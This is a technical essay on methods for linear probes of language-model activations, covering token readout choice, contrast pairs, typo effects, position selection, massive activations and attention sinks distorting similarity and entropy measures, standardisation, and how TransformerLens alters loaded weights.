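A second example is *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), which trained probes to detect an error in an earlier step of a multi-step arithmetic problem. Judged by AUROC at their best layers, the two readouts were almost equally good. Across five model variants, the last token reached 0.985 to 0.994 and the mean 0.980 to 0.997.

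At layer 0, however, the last token gave exactly 0.500 and the mean about 0.91. From the last-token result, together with a jump of 0.38 to 0.41 between layers 0 and 1, Goel and colleagues infer that the signal arises from the model's computation and not from the identity of the tokens. The mean points to a different account. In their numbering, layer 0 is the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP has run. If n_v is the number of times vocabulary item v occurs in the prompt and e_v is its embedding, the average activation there is

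mean at layer 0 = sum over v of (n_v / T) · e_v

A linear probe on this average is a weighted word count, so an AUROC of 0.91 means that the words and digits in the prompt are enough to reveal most of the errors. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, the size of numbers and text length can correlate with the label. They attribute the layer-0 result to the average including tokens that the network processed after the error, but this cannot be the explanation because the network has not processed any tokens at layer 0.

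If every prompt ends with the same token, the last-token embeddings at layer 0 are all identical, so the result there is uninformative. At layer 1, the last-token result jumps to about 0.88 to 0.91, close to what the mean over tokens achieves at layer 0. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly computes an average of the earlier tokens (after a linear transformation), so the first layer could produce most of the jump by carrying word information to the last position. The jump shows when the information reaches that token, which may be later than when it becomes available in the prompt.

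The probes may still detect something more general in deeper layers. Goel and colleagues trained them on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, such as wrong units or off-by-one results. At the best layer, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type. This is better evidence for a general representation of errors than the contrast between layers 0 and 1.

### Why averaging a contrast pair divides by its length

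For one common type of probe, which uses contrast pairs, averaging activations over all tokens adds no information beyond the last token's activation. A contrast pair is two copies of a text that differ only in their final token, and the probe uses the difference between the two copies' activations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) build such pairs by adding "Is this claim true? Yes" to one copy of a claim and "Is this claim true? No" to the other.

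Let both copies have L tokens, with activations y_1, …, y_L for the "Yes" version and n_1, …, n_L for the "No" version. The difference between their means is

ȳ − n̄ = [(y_1 − n_1) + … + (y_(L−1) − n_(L−1)) + (y_L − n_L)] / L

The first L − 1 tokens are the same in both copies. Since attention is causal, their activations cannot depend on the final token, so y_t = n_t for every t < L. All terms but the last are zero, which leaves

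ȳ − n̄ = (y_L − n_L) / L

Gorbett and colleagues checked this on 5,030 factual statements. The averaged difference and the last-token difference pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99999 and a minimum of 0.99988. The ratio of their lengths matched the number of tokens with an average error of 0.002.

The division matters when texts vary in length. The short factual statements had a median of 17 to 20 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and the film reviews 194 to 196. After division, the same last-token difference is therefore about ten times smaller in a typical film review than in a typical statement, and a threshold from one dataset does not fit the other. Division can also change which text scores higher. A last-token score of 10 becomes 0.1 in a text of 100 tokens, while a score of 4 becomes 0.2 in a text of 20.

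When Gorbett and colleagues switched from averaging activations over tokens to reading the last token, the AUROC of their difference-of-means probes rose by 0.022 on average, while that of their logistic regression probes did not change. The difference-of-means probes gained most on a dataset with long claims. Their AUROC did not improve on short factual statements, but the share of those statements they classified as true fell from 66% to 55%. The rate at which two models' probes both classified the same false claim as true fell from 11.0% to 9.1% with difference-of-means and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic regression. The paper's main conclusions held with both readouts.

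The derivation requires that the differing token come last. If a chat template adds an end-of-turn marker and a role marker after "Yes" or "No", the activations at those markers can also differ, and the average then combines three differences instead of one. The derivation also fails if "Yes" and "No" have different numbers of tokens.

In a contrast pair, one copy always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the difference between their final-token activations contains a large component that is the same for every claim. On the factual statements, this component was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims, and up to 4.2 times in some models. A supervised linear probe can compensate by adjusting its threshold, but Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a truth direction without labels, can fail completely. It looks for a direction that gives the two copies opposite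 answers, and the direction separating "Yes" from "No" does that. Subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and likewise for the "No" copies, removes the component.

### How far a typing error reaches

Typos in a prompt affect some token positions much more than others. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) compared activations for prompts with and without ordinary typos in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the edited token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. The angle did not systematically grow or shrink with depth.

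For two vectors of length R at an angle θ, the distance between them is

|x′ − x| = 2R · sin(θ/2)

A rotation of 43 to 56 degrees moves the activation by 0.73 to 0.94 times its own length. A shift this large can change a linear probe's score considerably if it lies along the probe direction.

The rotation fell below 15% of its size at the typo within about ten tokens, and the decline was similar in all three models. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the user's message rotated the activation at the end by only 3 to 5 degrees, while two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart there on average. The effect probably fades because only the edited token's embedding changes. Later tokens keep their own embeddings and receive the change only through attention, mixed with information from the rest of the text.

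A probe that reads a single token near the end of a message can become noticeably less reliable on text with ordinary typos, while probes that combine many positions are usually less affected.

The decay with distance also suggests a remedy. David and colleagues append a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the probe at the end of that text. They then remove the text from the model's cache so that it doesn't affect the answer. The probe needs training at the new position because the activations there differ from those at the end of the message.

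### Choosing a position without using the test set

Trying many positions on the test set and reporting the best one inflates the result. Suppose twenty positions all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the twenty would average about 0.76. Estimates from the same texts tend to err in the same direction, so the real inflation is usually smaller. But searching over 32 layers as well raises the number of candidates to 640, which can increase the inflation.

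The probe's purpose narrows the choice of position before any data are collected. A monitor that must block a request before the model answers can read only the prompt. One that judges a finished answer can read the end of that answer, and one that should stop a harmful answer midway needs a score at every token. If the property depends on one identifiable word, that word is a good candidate. If the property can appear anywhere in a long text, the candidates should include an attention probe or a rolling mean.

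Comparing the remaining candidates requires three separate sets of data, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. For truthfulness, the researchers estimated the probe directions on 408 questions, chose the best direction for each readout on another 204, and compared the readouts on the last 205. They kept all answers to a question in the same set. To test whether differences could be due to chance, they resampled the questions 1,000 times and corrected for all 18 comparisons. Someone who wants a single readout can also choose it on the second set and use the third only once.

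When there is too little data for three sets, nested cross-validation serves the same purpose. For each test fold, researchers choose the position and layer using only the other folds, then score that choice on the test fold. Goel and colleagues chose the layer and the readout using the same cross-validation scores they reported. An AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for inflation, but the same practice could be misleading if the scores were around 0.65.

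Dimofte and colleagues offer a way to choose positions without labels or probe training. They use a "lens", a mathematical transformation that turns an intermediate activation into probabilities for the words the model is ready to produce. For a set V of words related to the property, such as "left", "up" and their translations for the direction of movement, they compute

loudness = log(sum of the lens probabilities of all words in V)

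and read the probe where this value is highest. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens was right 75.1% of the time at the loudest positions and 65.5% at random ones. The advantage remained after they removed the direction words themselves and the two tokens on either side. Position also mattered more than depth. Probes trained and tested at loud positions beat those at random positions by 12 to 16 percentage points in every layer, while accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The method still needs a suitable word list and a lens for the model, and so far they have shown that it works for only one property in one environment.

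If several positions perform equally well on the selection data, the choice can depend on other criteria. For Gemma-3, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* chose the end-of-turn marker because adding the probe direction there also had the strongest effect on the model's choices. Printing the token that the code reads is a useful check for any position, since the last position in a padded batch may hold padding. The sign of the probe also has to be fixed before the test, because flipping it afterward can turn an AUROC of 0.3, as for Nemotron3-49B, into 0.7.

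## Averaging over tokens when one of them has an extreme norm

A token vector with a norm a hundred times larger than the others dominates an average over tokens, even though each token has equal weight. The effect on a linear probe depends mainly on whether the texts differ in length. Measures of similarity, entropy and dimension can be misleading even when all texts are equally long, and several papers have used such measures to explain how language models process text.

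### A fixed offset or a length signal

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the first token has nearly the same vector b in every text, with a norm (length) of 1,000, while the other tokens' vectors x_1, x_2, … have norms of about 10. For a text of T tokens, the average is

mean = b/T + (x_1 + … + x_(T−1)) / T

The first term has a norm of 1,000/T, which is 50 for a text of 20 tokens and 5 for a text of 200. The second term has a norm of at most about 10, and usually much less, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

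If every text has 20 tokens, the first token adds the same vector, b/20, to every average. This shifts every score by w·b/20, which the probe's constant can absorb during training. In a difference of means, b/20 cancels because both class averages contain it. The first token therefore does no harm here, but the threshold is valid only for averages that include it.

If the texts differ in length, the added score is w·b/T, which no single constant can absorb. The difference of means becomes

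w = difference in content + b × (average of 1/T over positives − average of 1/T over negatives)

Suppose harmful requests have 20 tokens, harmless ones have 25, and the difference in content has a norm of 1. The second term then has a norm of 1,000 × (1/20 − 1/25) = 10. The gap between the two classes' average scores equals the squared norm of w, so if the terms are at right angles, length contributes 100 to the gap and content contributes 1. This probe would separate the classes very well, but only because it detects short texts. If the harmful requests in new data were longer than the harmless ones, it would give the harmless ones higher scores.

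Logistic regression could avoid the problem with weights orthogonal to b, but if length predicts the label, using b lowers the training loss. The usual penalty on large weights also favours b, because the averages differ by tens along it and so it needs only a small weight.

When both classes have the same mix of lengths, length cannot predict the label, but it can still add noise. With a weight of 0.1 along the direction of b, the scores of a 10-token text and a 40-token text differ by 7.5 because of length alone.

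The example also assumes that b is the same in every text, which is roughly true only if all texts start with the same token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the vector at position zero is normally constant across prompts in Llama-3.2-3B but varies with the input in Qwen, which has no BOS token. Even a small relative variation matters. In LLaMA-2-7B without a BOS token, the largest activation has a standard deviation of 141. Averaging over 20 tokens reduces this to about 7, which is still about 35 times the median activation.

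### Why almost any two texts look alike

Cosine similarity has no constant that could absorb the offset. Suppose two 20-token texts are about unrelated subjects, so that the content parts of their averages are at right angles to each other and to b, with a norm of 3 each. Their cosine should be zero. With the shared term of norm 50, it is

2,500 / (2,500 + 9) = 0.996

When Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the activations of related concepts in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones. The study therefore excluded position zero in its three decoder-only models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B). *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already found an average cosine above 0.99 between any two tokens at position zero in layers 2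 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Between tokens at other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

Even with the first token excluded, Cárdenas Piepereit got implausible results from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in another. CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 in the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, but 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions of the same models with random weights, which would mean that training destroys almost all similarity. A measure that only compares each input's nearest neighbours more plausibly showed higher similarity for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit blames the CKA results on a few dimensions with very large values, but the study did not test this by removing them.

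### How one long row lowers the entropy of a layer

To describe a whole layer, researchers often stack the token vectors of a text into a matrix X with one row per token. The squared singular values σ_1², σ_2², … of this matrix divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that gets the most. If p_j is the share of direction j, the entropy is

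H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

H is zero if all rows lie along one line and log k if they are spread equally across k directions. The exponential of H, called the effective rank, therefore estimates how many directions the rows are spread across.

In many language models, the entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end, a pattern known as the compression valley. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that the valley is pronounced in models that predict the next token and milder in models that fill in masked tokens. Image models that generate their output step by step also have it.

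Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single long row is enough to produce such a valley. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's vector x_0, R the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens, and θ_i the angle between x_0 and x_i. They define

α = (|x_1|² cos²θ_1 + |x_2|² cos²θ_2 + …) / R

which is the share of the other tokens' squared length that lies along the direction of x_0. It is 0 if they are all at right angles to x_0 and 1 if they are all parallel to it. The theorem is

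σ_1² ≥ M + αR

The bound holds because σ_1² is the maximum of |Xv|² over unit vectors v. When v points along x_0, the first row contributes M to |Xv|² and the other rows together contribute αR, so σ_1² is at least M + αR.

With c = M/R and p = (c + α)/(c + 1), it follows that the top direction's share p_1 is at least p, and that

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

where r is the number of non-zero singular values. The right-hand side is the entropy that results if the top direction has exactly the share p and the others divide the rest equally.

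For an example, take 100 tokens of norm 1, all at right angles to one another, and add one more token at right angles to all of them. Then α is 0 and the bound is exact:

| Norm of the added token | Top direction's share | Entropy in nats | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added token | 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

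Every row of the table uses the same 100 original tokens, which are all orthogonal to one another. The entropy can therefore be near zero even when the content tokens are not compressed at all.

The entropy also depends on text length. If the token of norm 100 is among 1,000 tokens of norm 1 instead of 100, its share falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Short and long texts can therefore differ in "compression" at the same layer only because they have different numbers of tokens.

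### The ablation in LLaMA3-8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the BOS token's norm, the entropy and the sink rate in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. The entropy fell in the layers where the norm jumped, and layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the theoretical bound. α contributed little because αR was small compared with M.

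To test the cause, they ran LLaMA3-8B without the first MLP's contribution to the BOS token. The token's norm, normally at least a hundred times that of the other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped from 0.85–1.0 to zero. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in several steps, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed every step. They also mention models in which the sinks survived without the compression.

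It is harder to say how diverse the other tokens are in LLaMA3-8B, because the paper gives the entropy in bits but also calls it "normalized", which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. If the maximum of that scale is the logarithm of the token count, a value of 0.5 for a 200-token text corresponds to an effective rank of about 14. A value of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of only 1.4, so the tokens would remain highly compressed even without the massive activation.

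The ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms can rise without the first token's norm growing. In Gemma-7B, the BOS vector is long from the start, and the ratio rises because the other tokens' vectors shrink. Those vectors grow again in the late layers, and the entropy recovers.

### Compressed content or one long row

The ablation shows that the massive activation causes the fall in entropy, but it doesn't show what happens to the content tokens in a normal run. Removing the MLP's contribution also removes the attention sink, so later tokens attend differently and their activations change. A direct test would run the model as usual, delete the first row from the matrix, and recompute the entropy. Most published measurements use other methods.

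Some papers interpret low entropy as a property of all tokens. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalised entropy of a standard model falls to nearly zero in the middle layers, and concludes that the token representations have collapsed into a low-rank subspace. A model with narrower middle layers avoids the fall. By the theorem, both results could instead come from the norm of the first token, which might be less extreme in the narrower model. Comparing the token norms of the two models would help to decide between these explanations.

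Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a low-rank stage in 14 models answering multiple-choice questions, and argues that the models first compress the prompt and then compare the answers. Eliasof subtracts the average over all tokens before computing the effective rank, but this barely shrinks a first-token vector with an extreme norm. In a text of T tokens, a fraction 1 − 1/T of that vector's squared length remains in the matrix, or 99% when T is 100.

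Several of Eliasof's findings match what a massive activation at the first token would produce. The low-rank stage stayed at nearly the same depth when the prompts were reworded, persisted when placeholders replaced the answers, and was absent before training. Around this depth, MLPs lowered the effective rank while attention raised it. Similarly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS token's massive activation appears at a fixed layer regardless of the input, emerges early in training, and comes from the MLPs.

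Eliasof acknowledges that vector norms affect the size of the measurements more than the depth at which the minimum occurs. Another experiment suggests that the content tokens stay distinct. At the low-rank stage, Eliasof replaced the activations of one answer option with those of a different option from a matching prompt. The model then preferred the new option in about one in ten examples, so the activations must still contain information about which option they belong to.

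*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a closely similar case in a genomic model. The effective rank dropped at layer 11, the same layer where the norms of a few tokens, most often the first, rose sharply. The paper concludes that the representation is unreliable beyond that layer, and its measurements do vary more between repeated runs there. But a few extreme tokens could explain both the drop in rank and the added variation.

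Other results indicate that part of the compression is real. *PruneCheck* (2026) examined a model that controls robots from images and instructions. In its middle layers, the participation ratio, another estimate of the number of directions in use, was between 1.08 and 1.14. A single direction, written by the MLP in the fourth layer, held 97.3% of the variance in that layer's output. Removing this direction raised the ratio to 9.76, so it caused most of the apparent collapse, but the remaining variance was still spread over fairly few directions. Removing a direction also differs from removing a token, because it changes every row that has a component along that direction.

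The forum post *Part 1*, the first in a series on token clusters, scaled every token vector to length one so that no token could dominate through its norm. The tokens still clustered in GPT-2 small, where about 87% to 97% of token pairs on long prompts had a cosine above 0.9. An untrained ALBERT model showed no such clustering. But the post did not subtract the average vector first, so the high cosines could come from a few large dimensions that all tokens share, even if the tokens differ in every other dimension.

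After the first row is removed, the top direction's share among the remaining tokens is at least the theorem's α, by the same argument as in the proof. A high α therefore means that the content tokens are concentrated along the first token's direction, while a low α doesn't rule out concentration along another direction. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that the other tokens in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B gradually turn towards the sink token in deeper layers, so α should grow with depth. Papers on compression could report both α and the entropy computed without the first row next to the usual figure.

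The distinction also matters for choosing a layer to probe. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear classifiers worked best at 25% to 75% of depth, where compression is strongest, and suggest that compression makes the relevant features easier to read. But a fall in entropy that comes from the first row doesn't change the other rows, so it cannot by itself make them easier to classify. The attention sink could make them easier to classify, because it limits how much the tokens mix.

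### A correction in a study of protein models

One study did repeat its analysis without the extreme tokens. Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, examined models trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They treated the activations along each of 1,377 proteins as a curve and asked how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences between these curves. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, the effective dimension is

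(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

This equals k for k equal variances and is close to 1 if one variance dominates.

The first version of the paper included the BOS token for the ESM2 models and the end-of-sequence token for the Ankh model. Both tokens have much larger norms than the amino acid tokens and no biological meaning. In an erratum, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen removed them and updated the figures. The effective dimension rose, but it still expanded and then contracted over the layers.

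The results of their second analysis did not change significantly. They built two networks linking each amino acid to its nearest neighbours, one based on the protein's physical structure and the other on the model's activations, and compared them. An extreme token barely affects this comparison because it is so far from all other tokens that it is rarely among their nearest neighbours. The neighbour-based measure in Cárdenas Piepereit's study was probably more stable for a similar reason.

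The erratum is only indirect evidence about compression valleys, because it concerns differences between proteins, while the valley concerns those between the tokens of one text. It does show that the correction can change the reported values without removing the trend over layers.

### Which tokens to leave out

The simplest rule is to keep the first token in the input but leave it out of the average. Probes that average only over a model's response exclude the first token automatically. If the model has no BOS token, the rule discards the first token of the text, and a one-token text leaves nothing to average.

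Some researchers exclude a fixed number of tokens. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a method for compressing the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. The method uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variance. This loses more information about the first few tokens than about later ones, so the method leaves the first four uncompressed. At 64-fold compression, compressing those four as well sharply reduced the benchmark scores of Llama-3.1-8B. In two other models, it reduced scores only on tasks with long inputs. The difference appeared only at high compression, so tests at lower compression could have missed it.

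A rule based on position misses extreme tokens later in the text. In the example with 100 tokens, if a full stop also has norm 100 and points in the same direction as the first token, deleting the first token leaves the entropy at about 0.10. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that, in a speech recognition model built on Llama, tokens that became sinks in the middle of the input had large values in the same dimensions as the BOS token and pointed in nearly the same direction. Rotating them away from the BOS token's direction removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token towards it created both.

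Tokens with extreme norms can be identified by the size of their activations or by their cosine similarity to the first token's vector. But a rule that excludes tokens based on their activations can remove different tokens from the two classes, for instance if one class contains more full stops. Comparing the number of tokens excluded from each class reveals this.

Outliers can also occur in particular dimensions across many tokens. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted how the average activation of each vocabulary item changes from layer to layer. They subtracted the overall average before computing any similarity, and gave the BOS token its own category in their model of attention. Leaving out the outliers improved their predictions further.

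Removing any set of rows can change an estimate of dimension, so an exclusion rule needs a control. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) used one, although it studied input embeddings and its outliers were unusually short vectors. Removing them lowered the estimated dimension by up to 90%, while removing the same number of other rows raised it. For a probe, the equivalent control is to drop one randomly chosen content token from each text. If dropping the first token changes the result much more than dropping a random one, the original average depended on the extreme vector.

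## Scaling the activations and choosing which version of them to read

Even after extreme tokens are removed, a few dimensions of the residual stream can be hundreds of times larger than the rest, and some ways of building a probe handle this badly. Two libraries can also return different activations for the same model, text and layer.

### How one large dimension can spoil a probe

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and a dataset contains equal numbers of these four:

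- true statements: (100, 1) and (−100, 1)
- false statements: (100, −1) and (−100, −1)

The second coordinate gives the label and the first is irrelevant. A probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every statement correctly, but the usual methods may not find it.

Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps. With a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight w_j by

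1 − η·λ_j

where η is the learning rate and λ_j is the average of x_j² over the dataset. Here λ_1 is 10,000 and λ_2 is 1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error in w_1 grows ninefold at every step. With 0.0001, w_1 is correct after one step, but w_2, the only weight that matters, needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error. This is poor conditioning: the largest dimension limits the learning rate, and the small ones then learn very slowly. Optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, reduce the problem but do not always remove it.

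Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, also affects the dimensions unequally. To contribute 1 to the score, the first coordinate needs a weight of only 0.01, while the second needs a weight of 1. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, the second weight's penalty is 10,000 times as large. If both coordinates predicted the label, a regularised probe would rely almost entirely on the first, even if it were somewhat less reliable.

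A difference of means needs no training, but dimensions with large values add noise to it. With 200 random statements per class, the class averages of the first coordinate typically differ by about 10 by chance, while those of the second differ by 2, so the direction is roughly (10, 2). The first coordinate contributes ±1,000 to each score and the second ±2, so with a threshold of zero the probe is right half the time.

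Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The activations for a true and a false statement, (100, 1) and (100, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, while those for two true statements, (100, 1) and (−100, 1), have a cosine similarity of −0.9998.

Standardisation replaces each coordinate by

z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

where μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation over the training set. All coordinates in the example become 1 or −1. Gradient descent can then find both weights in one step, the penalty treats them equally, and the noisy difference of means becomes about (0.1, 2), which classifies every statement correctly.

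But standardisation also enlarges dimensions that contain mostly noise. If a dimension barely varies in the training set, σ_j is close to zero, so a small change in new data produces a huge z_j. Adding a small constant to σ_j or dropping such dimensions prevents this.

### Similarity measured by a handful of dimensions

Real activations can be as lopsided as the example. *All Bark and No Bite* calls the dimensions that cause this "rogue dimensions". In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two earlier layers, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

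A dimension with a large mean but no variance pushes all cosines towards 1, but the other dimensions still determine how pairs differ. A dimension with a large variance determines which pairs look similar. To separate these effects, *All Bark and No Bite* removed the most influential dimensions and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining ones explained. With one dimension removed, the rest explained 2.8% in the final layer of XLNet, 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT and 82% in the final layer of GPT-2. Removing three reduced the GPT-2 figure to 23%.

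The model does not necessarily depend on the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity as much as the cosine does. When the researchers set single dimensions to zero, the ones that changed the predictions most were not the ones that dominated the cosine. After standardisation, the cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

The effect of standardisation depends on the texts as well as the model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared noun compounds with their synonyms and ranked the cosine similarities before and after standardisation. For LLaMA2, the two rankings correlated at 0.96 on natural English sentences but at 0.65 on neutral English ones. A check on one dataset therefore does not show that standardisation is harmless on another.

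### A difference between models that came from training the probe

Kim, Shin and Park (2026) encountered the conditioning problem in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* when they compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model, one standard and one with gated attention, which lets each head reduce its own output. The largest activation they observed was 17,536 in the standard model, at the first token, and 378 in the gated one. Averaged over texts and layers, the longest token vector in the standard model had a norm of 11,855 and the largest coordinate was 11,840, so one coordinate accounted for almost all of the vector's length.

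They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the next token of texts from WikiText-2, each at most 128 tokens long, and measured cross-entropy on the test set. They repeated the evaluation without the first position to see whether the attention sink alone was responsible. The results depended on how they prepared the activations and how long they trained:

| Activations | Training | Standard model compared with gated model |
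|---|---|---|
| Raw | one epoch, learning rate 0.001 | much higher loss in layers 8 to 28, worse than a uniform guess |
| Standardised | one epoch, learning rate 0.001 | large gap mostly gone; a smaller one in layers 8 to 17, which vanishes without the first position |
| Standardised | up to five epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | comparable loss at all depths, with or without the first position |

The paper plots the losses as curves without giving their numerical values. For reference, the uniform guess has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

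A probe can always match the uniform guess by setting all its weights to zero, so the losses above that level in the first row show that training went wrong, whatever the activations contain. With an activation of 17,536, changing one weight by 0.001 moves a score by 17.5, which multiplies the odds of a token by about 40 million. Read alone, the first row would have suggested that the standard model loses information about the next token in its middle and late layers, and that gating preserves it. That would have sounded plausible because attention sinks and massive activations appear in the same layers.

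Kim and colleagues conclude that both models hold comparable information and that gating makes it easier for a linear probe to read. Standardisation cannot have added the missing information, because every linear probe on standardised activations corresponds to one on raw activations:

w·z + b = sum over j of (w_j/σ_j)·x_j + (b − sum over j of w_j·μ_j/σ_j)

The gap that remained in layers 8 to 17 probably has a similar cause. If one token in a text of 128 has an extreme value in some dimension and the others are near zero there, its standardised value is √127, or about 11.3, however large the original value was, so it remains an outlier. Dividing by the standard deviation also almost erases the differences between ordinary tokens in that dimension. Longer training closed most of the gap, which could not have happened if the first token had lost its information.

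This test was demanding because the probe had to choose among all tokens in the vocabulary after one pass through the data. A yes-or-no probe trained to convergence should be less sensitive to scaling. Kim and colleagues also changed the learning rate and the number of epochs together and showed no results for raw activations under the longer schedule, so it is unclear whether slower training would have been enough without standardisation.

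The equation above can be used to check other studies. Without regularisation, raw and standardised activations allow exactly the same linear probes, so if their training losses differ greatly, at least one of the two probes has not converged.

Standardisation can reveal a difference that raw activations do not show. In the gated model, Kim and colleagues split the attention output into components and measured how much of each survived the gate. Before standardisation, the components most aligned with attention sinks kept 4.7% of their energy and the least aligned kept 4.4%. After standardisation, the figures were 74.0% and 94.5%, so the gate appeared to weaken sink-related directions selectively. The two measures differ in more than scale, because the first is taken on single components and the second on all variance along a direction. Still, whether gating appears selective depends on which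 version of the activations one examines.

### What TransformerLens changes when it loads a model

For years, TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights by default when loading it. The aim was to make the model easier to interpret without changing its predictions. Four steps affect the activations a probe might read:

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding normalisation weights into the next layer | output of each normalisation step | residual stream |
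| Centring the weights that write to the residual stream | residual stream, which loses its mean | normalised activations |
| Folding value biases into the output bias | mixed values of each attention head, by a constant | total output of the attention sublayer |
| Centring the output matrix | all next-token scores of a position, by the same amount | next-token probabilities |

Folding combines LayerNorm's learned weights and biases with the following matrix multiplication into a single matrix and bias. It doesn't change the residual stream, but it changes the scale of the values a probe reads from the normalisation step's output.

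Centring affects the residual stream itself. Let d be the number of dimensions, m(x) the mean of the d numbers in x, and **1** the vector whose entries are all one. The residual vector is a sum of everything that the embedding and the sublayers have written. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean from every contribution subtracts it from the total:

x′ = x − m(x)·**1**

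The sublayers behave as before, because LayerNorm removes the mean anyway, and only the component along the all-ones direction disappears. For a saved probe, the score becomes

w·x′ = w·x − m(x)·(w_1 + … + w_d)

Subtracting an activation's mean across its dimensions leaves a linear probe's score unchanged only if the probe's weights add up to zero or the mean is already zero. Otherwise, the score shifts by an amount that varies from text to text, so a new threshold cannot fully correct it.

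A retrained probe loses very little, because it can still use d − 1 of the d directions (767 of 768 in GPT-2 small). The lost direction would matter only if the label were closely tied to the mean.

Centring can change norms and cosines much more. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) both have a mean of 2 and a norm of 3.74, and the cosine between them is 0.71. Subtracting the mean turns them into (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which have a norm of 1.41 and a cosine of −1. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) would give the first vector a score of 3 before centring and 1 afterwards. The difference between the two vectors stays at (2, −2, 0) because their means are equal. Similarly, centring does not change the difference between two class means if the vectors in each class have the same mean on average. Massive activations increase the effect on other coordinates. In a vector of 768 numbers, one value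 of 3,000 raises the mean by 3.9, and centring subtracts that amount from every coordinate.

Centring, which removes the mean, preserves the computation in models with LayerNorm but would change it in models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. The TransformerLens code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* allows folding for RMSNorm, but according to its comments, the centring that normally goes with it should be disabled. The loader turns off both folding and centring for OLMo 2, which places its normalisation elsewhere in the block, and also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models. Default settings can therefore process models in the same study differently.

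Version 3 of TransformerLens introduced a loading class, TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's original weights by default. The old class is deprecated but still available, and it still processes the weights. Moving a project to the new class can therefore change its activations even if the model and text stay the same. Researchers can restore the old behaviour with `enable_compatibility_mode`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, this changes the weights in place, so researchers must reload the model to get the originals back. The function's `no_processing=True` option provides the old activation names without changing the weights.

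For a probe that will run in another program, the original weights are usually the better choice, because serving software doesn't centre them. An existing residual-stream probe from a centred LayerNorm model does not need retraining. Subtracting the average of its weights from each weight gives

w′ = w − m(w)·**1**

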